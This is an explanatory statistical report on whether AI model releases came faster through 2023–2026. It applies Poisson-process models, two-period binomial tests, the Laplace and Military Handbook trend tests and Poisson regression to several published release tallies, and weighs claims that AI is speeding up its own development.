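# Are AI models being released at a rising rate? Statistical tests on release dates, benchmark records and efficiency records

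## Model releases as events in time

A model's release date is the day an AI laboratory makes it available to people outside the company, through an app, an API or a download. In 2026, several commentators counted releases, found that the gaps between them were shrinking, and took this as a sign that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reports in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this speeds up its work. The company uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its own successor unaided, and says it has not reached that point.

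Commentators use the term more loosely. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026), started from two release dates. OpenAI released a version of Codex, its programming model, on 18 December 2025 and a much stronger one less than two months later, whereas gaps of six months or a year had been common. He supposed that by the third update in a year, the next might need only a month. In June Ethan Mollick (2026) drew a similar inference about Anthropic and OpenAI alone. In September a chart of major models from those two companies spread on the social network X. It put the average gap between models at 73 days in 2023 and 18 days in 2026. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, reposted it and forecast one model a day in early 2027. Xinzhiyuan's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news article on the chart, attributed the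 trend to AI already helping to build the next AI.

Part of what these writers noticed could be chance. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic updated its top models on Tuesday, Meta and Google followed on Wednesday, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. Random events form clusters like this, with long gaps between them, even at a constant rate, so a busy week can be mistaken for acceleration. Telling the two apart requires first working out how much clustering a constant rate produces.

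### Three kinds of event

The date of a model release is easy to establish, but it is hard to interpret because the company chooses it. A count of releases measures how often laboratories choose to ship a product, and research is only one factor in that choice.

Counting benchmark records measures capability more closely than counting releases does. A model sets a record when it beats every earlier result on a given test, so a release that improves nothing adds to the number of releases but not to the number of records. But a test on which models already score near the maximum has little room for further records, no matter how fast the models improve.

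Someone sets an efficiency record by reaching a fixed result, such as a given model quality, with less time or computing power than anyone before. Because the result is fixed, these records help distinguish better methods from bigger budgets. If AI speeds up AI research, efficiency records are a natural place to look for the effect, though a trick that shortens a small public training run may not help with a large commercial one.

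### The rate and the constant-rate process

A point process is a random sequence of events in time, described by the times at which the events occur, $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$. The inequalities are strict because the theory, as *Lecture Notes* (Rasmussen, 2018) sets it out, assumes that no two events coincide, but models are sometimes released on the same day. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on one day in September 2026, Xinzhiyuan raised the running total of major models from 42 to 44. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026), a newsletter essay, instead counts a family of models that appears on one day as one release. Segreto's rule suits the theory better, since a constant-rate model assigns zero probability to a gap of exactly zero.

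The rate, or intensity, is the expected number of events per unit of time at a given moment. Write $\mathcal{H}_t$ for the history, meaning the times of all events before $t$. Then the rate is

$$\lambda^*(t) = \lim_{\Delta t \to 0} \frac{P(\text{an event in } [t, t+\Delta t) \mid \mathcal{H}_t)}{\Delta t}.$$

At a rate of two releases a month, for instance, the chance of a release on any given day is about 2/30, or 7%.

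In a constant-rate Poisson process this quantity is one number, $\lambda$, at all times and after any history. It is the usual null hypothesis, the account of the data that a claim of acceleration has to beat. The number of events $N$ in a stretch of length $t$ follows the Poisson distribution,

$$P(N = k) = \frac{(\lambda t)^k e^{-\lambda t}}{k!},$$

and the gaps between consecutive events follow the exponential distribution,

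$$P(\text{gap} > x) = e^{-\lambda x},$$

with a mean of $1/\lambda$. Exponential gaps have no memory: however long ago the last release was, the chance of one tomorrow stays the same. They are also very uneven. Half of them are shorter than 0.69 of the mean, and a few long ones make up the balance.

Such unevenness could also explain the short gap between Cowen's two dates. If OpenAI's gaps averaged six months and the release rate had not changed, the chance that the next gap would last less than two months would be $1 - e^{-2/6}$, or 28%; with an average of a year, it would be 15% (own calculation). The gap is also not a random sample, because its shortness prompted Cowen to write. He may well be right about OpenAI, but one gap is not enough to show it.

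### How often a constant rate produces a burst

An imaginary laboratory releases one model a month on average and never speeds up. For a single month, $\lambda t = 1$, and the Poisson formula gives these probabilities (own calculations throughout this example).

| Releases in a month | Probability | Expected months in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 18.4% | 2.2 |
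| 3 | 6.1% | 0.7 |
| 4 or more | 1.9% | 0.2 |

The chance of at least three releases in a given month is

$$P(N \ge 3) = 1 - e^{-1}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) \approx 0.080,$$

about 8%. An observer who named the month in advance would have some reason to be surprised. Nobody names the month in advance, though. Over a year there are twelve chances, and the probability that at least one month has three or more releases is

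$$1 - (1 - 0.0803)^{12} \approx 0.63.$$

So a laboratory whose release rate is not rising will still, in most years, have a month in which it triples its usual output. With five such laboratories releasing models independently, there are sixty laboratory-months in a year, and the probability that output triples in at least one of them is 99%.

The starting point of the count also matters. News articles tend to count from a launch ("the third model in four weeks"). After a release, the chance that at least two more follow within a month is $1 - 2e^{-1}$, or 26%, more than three times the chance of at least three releases in a calendar month chosen beforehand. The same laboratory will have four or five months without a release in a typical year, but news articles rarely report those.

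Londoners misjudged randomness in this way during the Second World War, when they believed that German flying bombs fell in clusters. To test the belief, the actuary R. D. Clarke, in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution* (1946), divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares, over which 537 bombs had fallen. Clustering would have left too many squares with no hits and too many with several. The Poisson formula predicted 226.7 squares with no hits and 8.7 with four or more, and the actual counts were 229 and 8. A standard test of fit gave a probability of 0.88 that chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least as large, so the data gave no support to clustering. The mathematician William Feller, in *Observations Fitting the Poisson Distribution*, drew the general lesson that to the untrained eye randomness looks like regularity or a tendency to cluster.

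Clarke chose an area where the average density of hits was nearly uniform, because mixing heavily and lightly bombed districts would have spoiled the Poisson fit even without clustering in the ordinary sense. Feller notes that counts of wrong telephone connections also fit the Poisson law well, except where the calls depend on one another, as on party lines. Unlike the bomb hits, releases from laboratories that watch each other's launches may also depend on one another.

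### Changing rates and gaps that are not exponential

If the constant-rate model fails, it can fail in more than one way, and only one of them is acceleration.

The rate may change with the calendar while events stay independent of one another. This is a Poisson process with a changing rate $\lambda(t)$. The number of events between times $a$ and $b$ still follows a Poisson distribution, with the mean

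$$\Lambda = \int_a^b \lambda(t)\,dt.$$

If the release rate rises in a straight line from one a month to three a month over a year, the expected number of releases in that year is 24. The handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a shortcut for changing rates, which is to approximate them by a series of constant rates, each covering a week or a month. Yearly counts of model releases are a crude version of this, because they don't show changes within the year. Whether a change is visible also depends on how long the observation lasts. The rate at which radium emits particles falls over the years as it decays, but Feller treats it as constant in an experiment made of 7.5-second intervals.

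Alternatively the long-run rate may stay the same while the gaps have some shape other than the exponential. In a renewal process the gaps are independent draws from one distribution, with density $g$ and cumulative distribution $G$, and the rate depends only on the time since the last event, at $t_n$:

$$\lambda^*(t) = \frac{g(t - t_n)}{1 - G(t - t_n)}.$$

A company that plans a launch every quarter has a low release rate just after a launch and a high one as the next date approaches, so its releases are more regular than those of a Poisson process. Other choices of $g$ produce tight clusters separated by long gaps. Rasmussen simulates a clustered, a Poisson and a regular sequence with roughly the same number of points in each, and the three look very different.

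A burst of releases could therefore come from a rising rate or from short gaps that cluster while the average gap stays the same. Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, reviews methods for machines that are repaired after they fail. Analysts usually test the gaps for a trend first, then use a renewal process if none appears and a model with a changing rate if one does. Skipping the test is risky because, when the gaps are shrinking, an average over all of them doesn't describe any particular period.

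### Jump sizes, the window and the open gap

Dates alone treat a minor update and a breakthrough as equals. To tell them apart, statisticians attach a quantity to each event and call it a mark. For earthquakes it is the magnitude. For benchmark records a natural choice is the jump size, the gain in capability over the previous record. Rasmussen writes the rate of events with jump size $\kappa$ as a product,

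$$\lambda^*(t, \kappa) = \lambda^*(t)\, f^*(\kappa \mid t),$$

where $f^*$ is the distribution of jump sizes at time $t$. The two factors can move separately. Events can become more frequent while the jumps shrink.

Every count also has an observation window, from a start at time 0 to an end at time $T$. The last event almost never falls exactly at the end, so the window closes on an unfinished gap. This is the open gap. An observer on that day knows only that it has lasted $T - t_n$ so far. *Neural Temporal Point Processes* (2021), a review of the field, includes this final stretch in its notation for the gaps, and Rasmussen's formula for the likelihood of the data has a factor for it. Under a constant rate that likelihood is

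$$L = \lambda^n e^{-\lambda T},$$

and the value of $\lambda$ that makes it largest is $n/T$, the number of events divided by the whole window, silence included.

Averaging only the finished gaps between releases misses a slowdown while it is under way. If models are released at the end of months 1, 2 and 3, and no more appear before the count stops at month 9, the finished gaps average one month, which suggests twelve releases a year. The maximum-likelihood estimate also includes the six months without a release, so it is three releases in nine months, or four a year.

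The opposite error occurs when the window closes on a launch day. The window then has no open gap, which for a Poisson process inflates the estimate $n/T$ by an average factor of $n/(n-1)$, or 8% for 14 events (own calculation). This bias is small but always towards acceleration, and commentators tend to write on launch days. The chart that Mostaque reposted, for example, circulated on 22 September, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released models.

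### Level, trend and progress

Determining whether laboratories release models more often than they used to requires comparing release counts from two periods and testing whether chance could explain the difference.

A release rate can be high without still rising. Suppose a laboratory makes 4, 4, 8 and 8 releases in four successive years. Its rate has doubled and is now flat, so these counts don't support a forecast of further doubling. A chart of the running total does not show this at a glance, because the total goes up with every release. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), an analysis of releases by five laboratories, points out that the rate is rising only if the slope of the chart gets steeper.

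Mostaque's forecast of a one-day gap in early 2027 assumes that the gap will shrink much faster than it has so far. The average gap fell from 73 days to 18 in three years, halving about every eighteen months. At that pace, it would reach one day in roughly six years, around 2032 (own calculation). The forecast makes more sense if he meant the whole industry, but then a chart of two companies is the wrong evidence for it.

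A rising release rate doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. The expected gain in capability per year is the number of releases per year times the average jump per release. Three releases a year that each add 5 points to an index give the same 15-point gain as twelve that each add 1.25. Segreto calls release frequency on its own "marketing noise" and asks for shorter gaps between releases together with jumps that don't shrink. That seems right, but the jumps have to be measured, and there is no agreed unit for measuring them.

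Mark Sullivan's Fast Company article, which appeared in Arabic as *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), explains how releases can increase faster than the technology improves. A laboratory can turn one flagship model into several cheaper or more specialised versions for different customers. Sol and Luna, for example, are versions of GPT-6 Astra. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that laboratories time releases to hold market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. In a CNBC interview reported in ITHome's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed part of the September rush to everyone being back from the summer holidays.

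It is even harder to infer from faster progress that AI is the cause. SwiftAlerts, though sympathetic to the idea, calls release cadence "a proxy, not proof" and notes that more funding or better management would raise the release rate in the same way. Cowen himself lists parts of a launch outside the research, including legal approval and a marketing plan. A company that shortened only its legal review would release its next model sooner without doing its research any faster.

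## What the published tallies of releases show

By most published tallies, AI companies released more models in 2025 than in 2023. The tallies differ widely on how many more, and on whether the rate kept rising in 2026.

Published counts for 2024 range from 12 to 944, and all of them could be correct because their compilers counted different things. Segreto counts 12 flagship releases, where a flagship is a laboratory's leading general-purpose model. *Prompt Migration* (2025), a paper on keeping software stable when its underlying model changes, puts the number of major language models at 15 to 18. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a report written by software, counts 55 releases. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 98 "notable" models from a database maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. Malik's *70 Years of AI* uses the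 whole database and counts 944.

### Counts of flagship models

Segreto's tally has the clearest rules. It covers text and reasoning models, but not image or video models, from seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Segreto checked the dates against the companies' announcements. He found 67 releases between 14 March 2023, when GPT-4 and the first Claude came out, and 16 July 2026. There were 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in 2026. The mean gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026.

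He assigns the last 23 releases to the first half of 2026, but the yearly figures add up to 67 only if they include Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July. Twenty-three releases in the 197 days to that date is a rate of about 43 a year, compared with 10 a year in the part of 2023 that he covers (own calculations). These rates are a few per cent too high because his window opens and closes on a launch day.

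SwiftAlerts applied a stricter rule to five of the same laboratories. It excluded point releases (small steps in the version number) so that a company couldn't raise its count by renumbering. That left 44 releases from early 2023 to June 2026. The rule is hard to apply consistently, however. SwiftAlerts counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as major releases, but a stricter reader might call both point releases.

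*Prompt Migration* reports two or three major releases in 2020 and more than ten in the first half of 2025. It takes these figures from other publications and gives them as ranges, so they are useful for checking roughly how many releases there were but too imprecise for measuring a trend.

### Larger trackers

Keenable's figures come from the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, a website that lists public language models from ten laboratories. The software extracted 223 releases, dated from June 2018 to 31 July 2026. Of these, 21 were in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, a fourfold rise in two years. OpenAI accounts for 63 of the 223, so its release habits strongly influence the series.

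Another 55 releases followed in the first seven months of 2026, which Keenable scales up to about 94 for the full year. Releases grew by 162% in 2024 and 53% in 2025, and on that estimate would grow by 12% in 2026 (own calculation). The tracker's figures therefore support the claim that releases became much more frequent after 2023, but give little support to the claim that the increase is getting faster.

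Keenable warns that its extraction may contain errors and that it does not review the reports its software generates. The yearly totals are plausible, but a difference of a few releases doesn't mean much.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code written by language models, contains a better-sourced list, with dates taken from model cards, technical reports, release notes and other announcements. The list has 338 releases from January 2025 to October 2026 and covers general-purpose, reasoning and code models but not models for a single field such as medicine. That is about 15 a month (own calculation), roughly twice the rate in the ten-laboratory tracker. The list gives only the month of each release, so it supports monthly counts but not measurements of gaps in days. Some rows cover more than one model.

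### Whether the rate rose during 2026

In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) counted releases by major laboratories from November 2025 to August 2026, using the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. He found an average of about 20 releases a month, with a flat trend. His article is mainly about which models customers pay for, and he does not list the laboratories he regards as major. Still, the flat trend is some evidence against the view that releases sped up steadily through the first half of 2026.

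A flat rate over nine months is compatible with a large rise over three years. Tunguz's series starts after most of the growth in Segreto's and Keenable's yearly figures. It also stops before September, which was an unusually busy month.

LM Market Cap's *Model Release Velocity*, a page on a website that tracks AI models, has data up to 6 November. Its monthly figures average 21.6 from January to July 2026, close to Tunguz's 20. The figures for August, September and October are 36, 59 and 34, an average of 43 (own calculations). Taken at face value, these figures show that the release rate doubled from August.

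The site's method is a reason for doubt. It counts a model's free or bulk-processing version as a separate release. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October produced four entries: the model, a Pro model, and a bulk-processing version of each. Of the 37 latest entries, five are free or bulk-processing versions of another model on the list. Counting each company at most once a day reduces the 37 entries to 28 launches (own count). The list also includes many small companies, and newcomers add to the total even if every established laboratory keeps releasing models at the same rate.

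The site's summary figures are even less reliable. It reports an average of 11.2 models a month over the past year, but its own monthly table averages 26. Dividing all 470 dated models on the site by 42 months gives 11.2, so the lower figure may be a mislabelled long-run average (own calculations). The site also classes the company Moondream as decelerating, although both of its listed models came out on 15 October, because it compares two models in one month with the same two models averaged over three months.

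A press count runs to a later date and covers fewer companies. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in a Hindi newspaper, lists 44 major proprietary models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released in 2026 up to 18 November. Twelve came out after 6 October, or one every 3.6 days, compared with one every 8.7 days earlier in the year (own calculation). But the newspaper reported on the six weeks after 6 October because they were busy, and its count ends on the day Google released a model. It also counts variants separately. Its list has 11 OpenAI models up to the end of September, whereas Sullivan, writing that month, counted six flagships.

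### Notable models in Epoch's database

The yearly counts from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, are the most carefully documented. They show 91 notable models in 2022, 119 in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025 this count fell by a fifth, while Segreto's tripled. Epoch's staff choose the models by hand, using criteria such as an advance in the state of the art, historical significance or a high citation rate.

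The "notable" category includes some models that "flagship" leaves out. OpenAI and Google alone had 31 notable models in 2025, compared with the 24 Segreto counts for all seven of his laboratories. The database also covers many fields besides language, and universities as well as companies. Industry's share of notable models has risen over the past decade and reached 87 of the 95 in 2025, when academia contributed one. A fall in academic models could therefore hide an increase from companies in the total.

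The 2025 count is probably incomplete too. Stanford HAI used a copy of the database from 12 February 2026, six weeks after the year ended. Epoch keeps adding older models, and papers take time to collect citations. The 2025 figure may well end up above the 2024 one, since they differ by only three models. The fall from 119 is larger and harder to explain by missing data. That fall is good evidence against the idea that important models of every kind are increasing in number, but weak evidence about how often the leading companies release products.

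| Tally | What counts as a release | Period | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiftAlerts | New flagships and major versions, five laboratories | Early 2023 to June 2026 | 44 | Rising at two of the five |
| Segreto | Flagship text and reasoning models, seven laboratories; same-day families count once | 14 March 2023 to 16 July 2026 | 67 | 8, 12, 24, then 23; mean gap 38, 29, 14, 8 days |
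| *Prompt Migration* | Major language models | 2020 to mid-2025 | Ranges only | 2–3 in 2020, 15–18 in 2024 |
| Keenable | Public language models, ten laboratories | June 2018 to 31 July 2026 | 223 | 21, 55, 84 in 2023–2025, then 55 |
| *Beyond Passing Tests* | Frontier and major open-weight language models | January 2025 to October 2026 | 338 | About 15 a month |
| Tunguz | Major laboratories' models in a commercial catalogue | November 2025 to August 2026 | About 20 a month | Flat |
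| LM Market Cap | Every listed entry, including free and bulk versions | December 2025 to 6 November 2026 | 310 | About 22 a month to July, 43 from August to October |
| Amar Ujala | Major proprietary models, four US companies; variants count separately | 1 January to 18 November 2026 | 44 | 12 in the last six weeks |
| Stanford HAI | Notable models in any field, chosen by hand | 2023 to 2025 | 312 | 119, 98, 95 |

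### Why figures for the same period differ

The largest differences between tallies come from deciding what counts as a separate model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a guide for software developers, lists eight models released between 9 and 18 November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each released two on a single day, so Segreto's same-day rule would count six launches. One was from Alibaba, which is not among his seven laboratories, so his tally would gain at most five. One of Anthropic's two, Claude Mythos 5.2, is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted, and some tallies would leave it out for that reason alone.

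The count depends just as much on how broad the catalogue is. For the first quarter of 2026, the newsletter AI Sustained's *Issue 003* (2026) quotes 255 "frontier-class" releases from the tracking site LLM Stats. LM Market Cap lists 51 for the same three months, and Tunguz's average implies about 60. The LLM Stats figure amounts to nearly three frontier models a day, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary meaning of "frontier". The newsletter also reports it second-hand, so the figure deserves little weight.

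Even a precise definition can create a trend in the count. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) describes several subsets of its database. The "large-scale" subset contains every model trained with at least $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. As computing gets cheaper, more models reach this fixed threshold, so the count can rise even if companies release models no more often. The "frontier" subset contains models that ranked in the top ten for training computation when they came out, so its threshold rises as the field uses more computation. An analyst could reach different conclusions about acceleration depending on which subset they counted.

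The number of laboratories affects the trend in a similar way. A tally that merges several laboratories' releases into one sequence is a pooled series, and its rate is the sum of their separate rates. If each laboratory releases a model every 60 days, the pooled series averages one release every 30 days with two laboratories and one every 8.6 days with seven (own calculation), even though no laboratory has sped up.

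That hypothetical fall is almost as large as the one Segreto measured between 2024 and 2026, from 29 days to 8. For this reason, he calls the industry-wide acceleration "largely a composition effect", and he notes that adding Alibaba, Mistral, Z.AI and MiniMax would shrink the gaps further. Tracking the same seven companies throughout doesn't solve the problem, because some were not yet releasing flagship models in early 2023. But new entrants can't account for the whole fall, because he finds that OpenAI and Anthropic also shortened the gaps between their own releases.

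The trackers also contain mistakes. DemandSphere (2026), a company that publishes a list of models, corrected six release dates in an audit in April 2026, when the list had 42 models. In September it checked its 18 OpenAI entries against OpenAI's documentation and found errors in nine, though some of the errors were in prices, which don't affect a count of releases. A wrong date changes yearly totals only if it puts a release in the wrong year, but a few wrong dates can distort the gaps between releases when those gaps are only a week long.

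### Mean gaps, median gaps and yearly counts

Tallies also look different because their compilers summarise them differently. The mean gap between releases gives almost the same information as the number of releases. Keenable's mean gaps of 17.4, 6.6 and 4.3 days are the length of a year divided by its yearly counts of 21, 55 and 84 releases. The claims that releases went from "one every 17 days to one every four" and "quadrupled in two years" are therefore the same finding, not separate evidence of a rising rate.

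Segreto averaged the gaps between releases, which could give a different answer from dividing the days in each period by his counts. Here the division gives similar figures of 36.6, 30.5, 15.2 and 8.6 days (own calculation), against his 38, 29, 14 and 8.

The median gap, which half the gaps fall below, can behave differently because it depends on how releases are spaced within the year. Three imaginary years illustrate this (own calculations, including the gap from each year's last release to the next year's first).

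| Pattern of releases | Releases | Mean gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced, one a month | 12 | 30 days | 30 days |
| Four bursts of three, five days apart within each burst | 12 | 30 days | 5 days |
| The same bursts, plus one release midway between each burst and the next | 16 | 23 days | 23 days |

If companies moved from even spacing to bursts, the median gap between releases would fall from 30 days to 5 with no extra releases. Adding four releases between the bursts would then raise the median to 23 days, even though models were coming out more often. Counting same-day variants separately lowers the median even more, since each extra variant adds a gap of zero. The number of releases per year doesn't depend on their spacing, so it is a more reliable measure than the median of whether the rate has risen.

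## Testing the counts for a rising rate

Segreto's tally suggests that flagship releases came almost twice as often in 2026 as in 2025, but Keenable's ten-laboratory tracker suggests that public language model releases as a whole barely sped up. Counts this small can vary a lot by chance, so both comparisons need a test.

### Comparing two periods

Let the earlier period last $L_1$ days and contain $N_1$ releases, and let the later one last $L_2$ days and contain $N_2$. If releases follow a Poisson process with rate $\lambda_1$ in the first period and $\lambda_2$ in the second, then $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent Poisson counts with means $\lambda_1 L_1$ and $\lambda_2 L_2$, and their sum is a Poisson count as well. Dividing the probability of a particular split by the probability of the total $n$ gives

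$$P(N_2 = k \mid N_1 + N_2 = n) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}, \qquad p = \frac{\lambda_2 L_2}{\lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2}.$$

This is a binomial distribution. If the rate never changed, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are equal and cancel, which leaves

$$p_0 = \frac{L_2}{L_1 + L_2}.$$

If the rate is constant, the probability that each release falls in the later period equals that period's share of the days. This is because, as Lindqvist states more generally, when events occur at a constant rate and their number is known, their times are uniformly distributed over the window.

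The p-value is the probability, under a constant rate, of a later count at least as high as the real one:

$$P(N_2 \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p_0^{\,j} (1-p_0)^{n-j}.$$

The test is one-sided because the claim is that the rate rose. It does not need an estimate of the underlying release rate, which nobody knows.

### 2025 against 2026

Segreto counts 24 releases in 2025 and 23 in 2026. The 2026 count runs to 16 July, so it covers 197 days, or 35% of the 562 days in total. At a constant rate, an average of 16.5 of the 47 releases would fall in that period, and the p-value for 23 or more is 0.035. Segreto writes that the 23 releases all came in the first half of the year, which would shorten the period to 181 days and give a rate ratio of 1.9 and a p-value of 0.018.

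The window ends on the day of a release, so that release is certain to fall in the later period and is not evidence about the rate. Leaving it out raises the p-value to 0.050. The tracker's list also ends on a release day, but the same correction changes little there. All figures in the table were calculated for this report.

| Tally and later window | 2025 | 2026 | Rate ratio | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
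| Segreto, to 30 June | 24 in 365 days | 23 in 181 days | 1.93 | 0.018 |
| Segreto, to 16 July | 24 in 365 days | 23 in 197 days | 1.78 | 0.035 |
| The same, without the closing launch | 24 in 365 days | 22 in 197 days | 1.70 | 0.050 |
| Keenable, to 31 July | 84 in 365 days | 55 in 212 days | 1.13 | 0.27 |
| The same, without the closing release | 84 in 365 days | 54 in 212 days | 1.11 | 0.31 |

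At the usual 5% level, Segreto's tally (to 16 July) shows a borderline significant rise, and the tracker's shows no significant rise. The two results are compatible because their exact 95% intervals for the rate ratio overlap, running from 0.96 to 3.3 in Segreto's tally and from 0.79 to 1.6 in the tracker's (own calculations). A true rise of 30%, for instance, would fit both.

Segreto's central estimate, a 78% rise, does not fit the tracker's data. If releases of all public language models had sped up that much, a test on the tracker's 139 releases would have had about a 95% chance of detecting it (own calculation), so a shortage of data alone is unlikely to explain the tracker's result.

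Flagship releases may still have sped up more than releases of other models. If every flagship in Segreto's tally is also on the tracker's list, which is likely but unchecked, the list has 60 other models in 2025 and about 32 in 2026. Their release rate fell slightly, while the share of flagships rose from 29% to about 42% (own calculations). Some of that shift could be due to labelling, because whether a model looks like a flagship depends partly on how its company presents it.

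Earlier years give clearer results. The tracker's count rose from 21 releases in 2023 to 55 in 2024 (p ≈ 0.00006) and to 84 in 2025 (p = 0.008). Segreto's count doubled from 12 in 2024 to 24 in 2025 (p = 0.032), with about the same p-value as his 2026 result (own calculations). There is very strong evidence that releases became more frequent after 2023, but only weak evidence of a further increase in 2026.

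### Tests that use every date

The two-window test does not account for when releases fell within each period. The Laplace test uses every release date to test whether releases fall later in the observation window, on average, than expected under a constant rate.

A date drawn uniformly from a window of length $T$ has a mean of $T/2$ and a standard deviation of $T/\sqrt{12}$. Adding up $n$ such dates and standardising the sum gives the test statistic

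$$U = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i - nT/2}{T\sqrt{n/12}},$$

which Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2018), in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, give for a count that stops on a fixed date. Under a constant rate $U$ follows a standard normal distribution approximately, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the one-sided 5% level.

Segreto published yearly counts rather than a list of dates, but placing each release in the middle of its year or part-year allows a rough version of the test. His window runs from 14 March 2023 to 16 July 2026, and its midpoint is in mid-November 2024. The average release falls six months later, in mid-May 2025. The standard error of that average is about 41 days, so $U$ is about 4.3, and chance alone would produce a value that high roughly eight times in a million (own calculations). This confirms that the pooled rate rose over the three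 years, but a pooled series can't show that any one company sped up.

The Military Handbook test, named after a US military guide to reliability, also uses every date but works with logarithms:

$$M = 2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{T}{t_i}.$$

Under a constant rate, $M$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $2n$. If the rate rises, more of the events fall near the end of the window, the ratios $T/t_i$ are closer to 1, and $M$ is small.

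Each test is the best available against one kind of trend. As Lindqvist explains, the Laplace test is optimal when the rate is log-linear,

$$\lambda(t) = e^{\alpha + \beta t},$$

so that it grows by the same percentage every year. The Military Handbook test is optimal when the rate follows a power law,

$$\lambda(t) = a\,b\,t^{\,b-1},$$

so that it grows by the same percentage every time the elapsed time doubles. The reason is visible in the likelihood. Given $n$, the log-likelihood of the dates under the log-linear model is

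$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i - n\ln\int_0^T e^{\beta t}\,dt,$$

and its slope at $\beta = 0$, where the rate is constant, is $\sum t_i - nT/2$. That is the top line of the Laplace statistic. The same step for the power law, at $b = 1$, gives $n - \sum \ln(T/t_i)$.

The two tests can point in opposite directions on the same data. Kvaløy and Lindqvist list 36 failures of a loading machine in a Swedish mine over 2,000 hours. The Laplace statistic for these failures is 0.605, which points slightly to a rising failure rate. The Military Handbook statistic is 80.5 against an expected 72, which points slightly to a falling one (own calculation). Seven of the failures came in the first 114 hours, and the logarithms in the Military Handbook statistic give such early events a heavy weight. The failure at hour 16 alone supplies 12% of the sum. Neither statistic is significant, but a third test, which Kvaløy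 and Lindqvist designed for rates that fall and then rise, did detect a trend in the same data. The two standard tests could likewise miss a trend in a laboratory's releases if a busy year was followed by a quiet one and then another busy one.

The Laplace test is the better choice for model releases because the claims under discussion are mostly of steady percentage growth, such as gaps that halve every year, which the log-linear model describes. The power law also needs a natural starting point, such as the day a machine was new, and AI releases have none. Segreto's series starts with the launch of GPT-4, so its first event has $t_1 = 0$ and the logarithm is infinite.

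### Stopping on a date or at an event

Both formulas assume that the observer fixed the end of the window without looking at the data. If the count stops at the $n$th release instead, that release takes over the role of the end date, and only the $n-1$ releases before it are scattered uniformly. The Laplace statistic becomes

$$U' = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} t_i - (n-1)\,t_n/2}{t_n\sqrt{(n-1)/12}},$$

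and the Military Handbook statistic loses two degrees of freedom. Anyone who uses the first formula on a count that ends with a launch adds an event at the very end of the window, where it pulls hardest towards a rise.

The opposite mistake is to stop on a date but drop the open gap since the last release. Kvaløy and Lindqvist cite earlier work that found this can cause considerable bias. Dropping an incomplete gap at the start does much less harm, since it loses some precision but introduces no bias. A count can therefore start at GPT-4's launch, provided that launch isn't itself counted as an event. Removing the first and last launches from Segreto's long series changes the Laplace statistic only from 4.3 to 4.4 (own calculation), because one correction raises it and the other lowers it. In the comparison of 2025 with 2026, only the last launch is at issue, and whether it is removed determines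 whether the result is significant.

### Estimating the growth rate

A small p-value doesn't say how fast the rate is rising. Poisson regression does. It treats the count $y_i$ in period $i$, which lasts $L_i$ years and has its midpoint at $m_i$, as a Poisson variable with mean $\mu_i$, and models the logarithm of that mean as a straight line:

$$\ln \mu_i = \ln L_i + \alpha + \beta m_i.$$

The term $\ln L_i$ adjusts for part-years, so the 2026 count does not need to be scaled up to twelve months. The model multiplies the rate by $e^{\beta}$ each year. Fitting it to the two tallies gives these results (own calculations).

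| | Segreto | Keenable |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the rate per year | 82% | 62% |
| 95% interval | 38% to 141% | 40% to 87% |
| Time for the rate to double | 14 months | 17 months |
| Actual counts, 2023 to 2026 | 8, 12, 24, 23 | 21, 55, 84, 55 |
| Counts on the fitted line | 6.4, 13.8, 25.2, 21.5 | 28.7, 46.7, 75.4, 64.1 |

The two tallies show fairly similar average growth but differ in how steady it is. Segreto's counts stay close to the line throughout, as they would under steady exponential growth. The tracker's counts fall below the line in 2023, rise above it in 2024 and 2025, and fall below it again in 2026, with 55 releases by the end of July where steady growth would have given 64.

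Adding a term in $m_i^2$ to the model tests whether the growth rate itself changed. The term is negative for the tracker, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, and makes no detectable difference for Segreto's tally (own calculations). So chance alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown in the tracker's yearly totals, and neither series shows growth getting faster. However, the slowdown might be exaggerated, because the tracker may have been behind with the most recent releases. Keenable's software extracted the list on 1 September and found no releases after 31 July.

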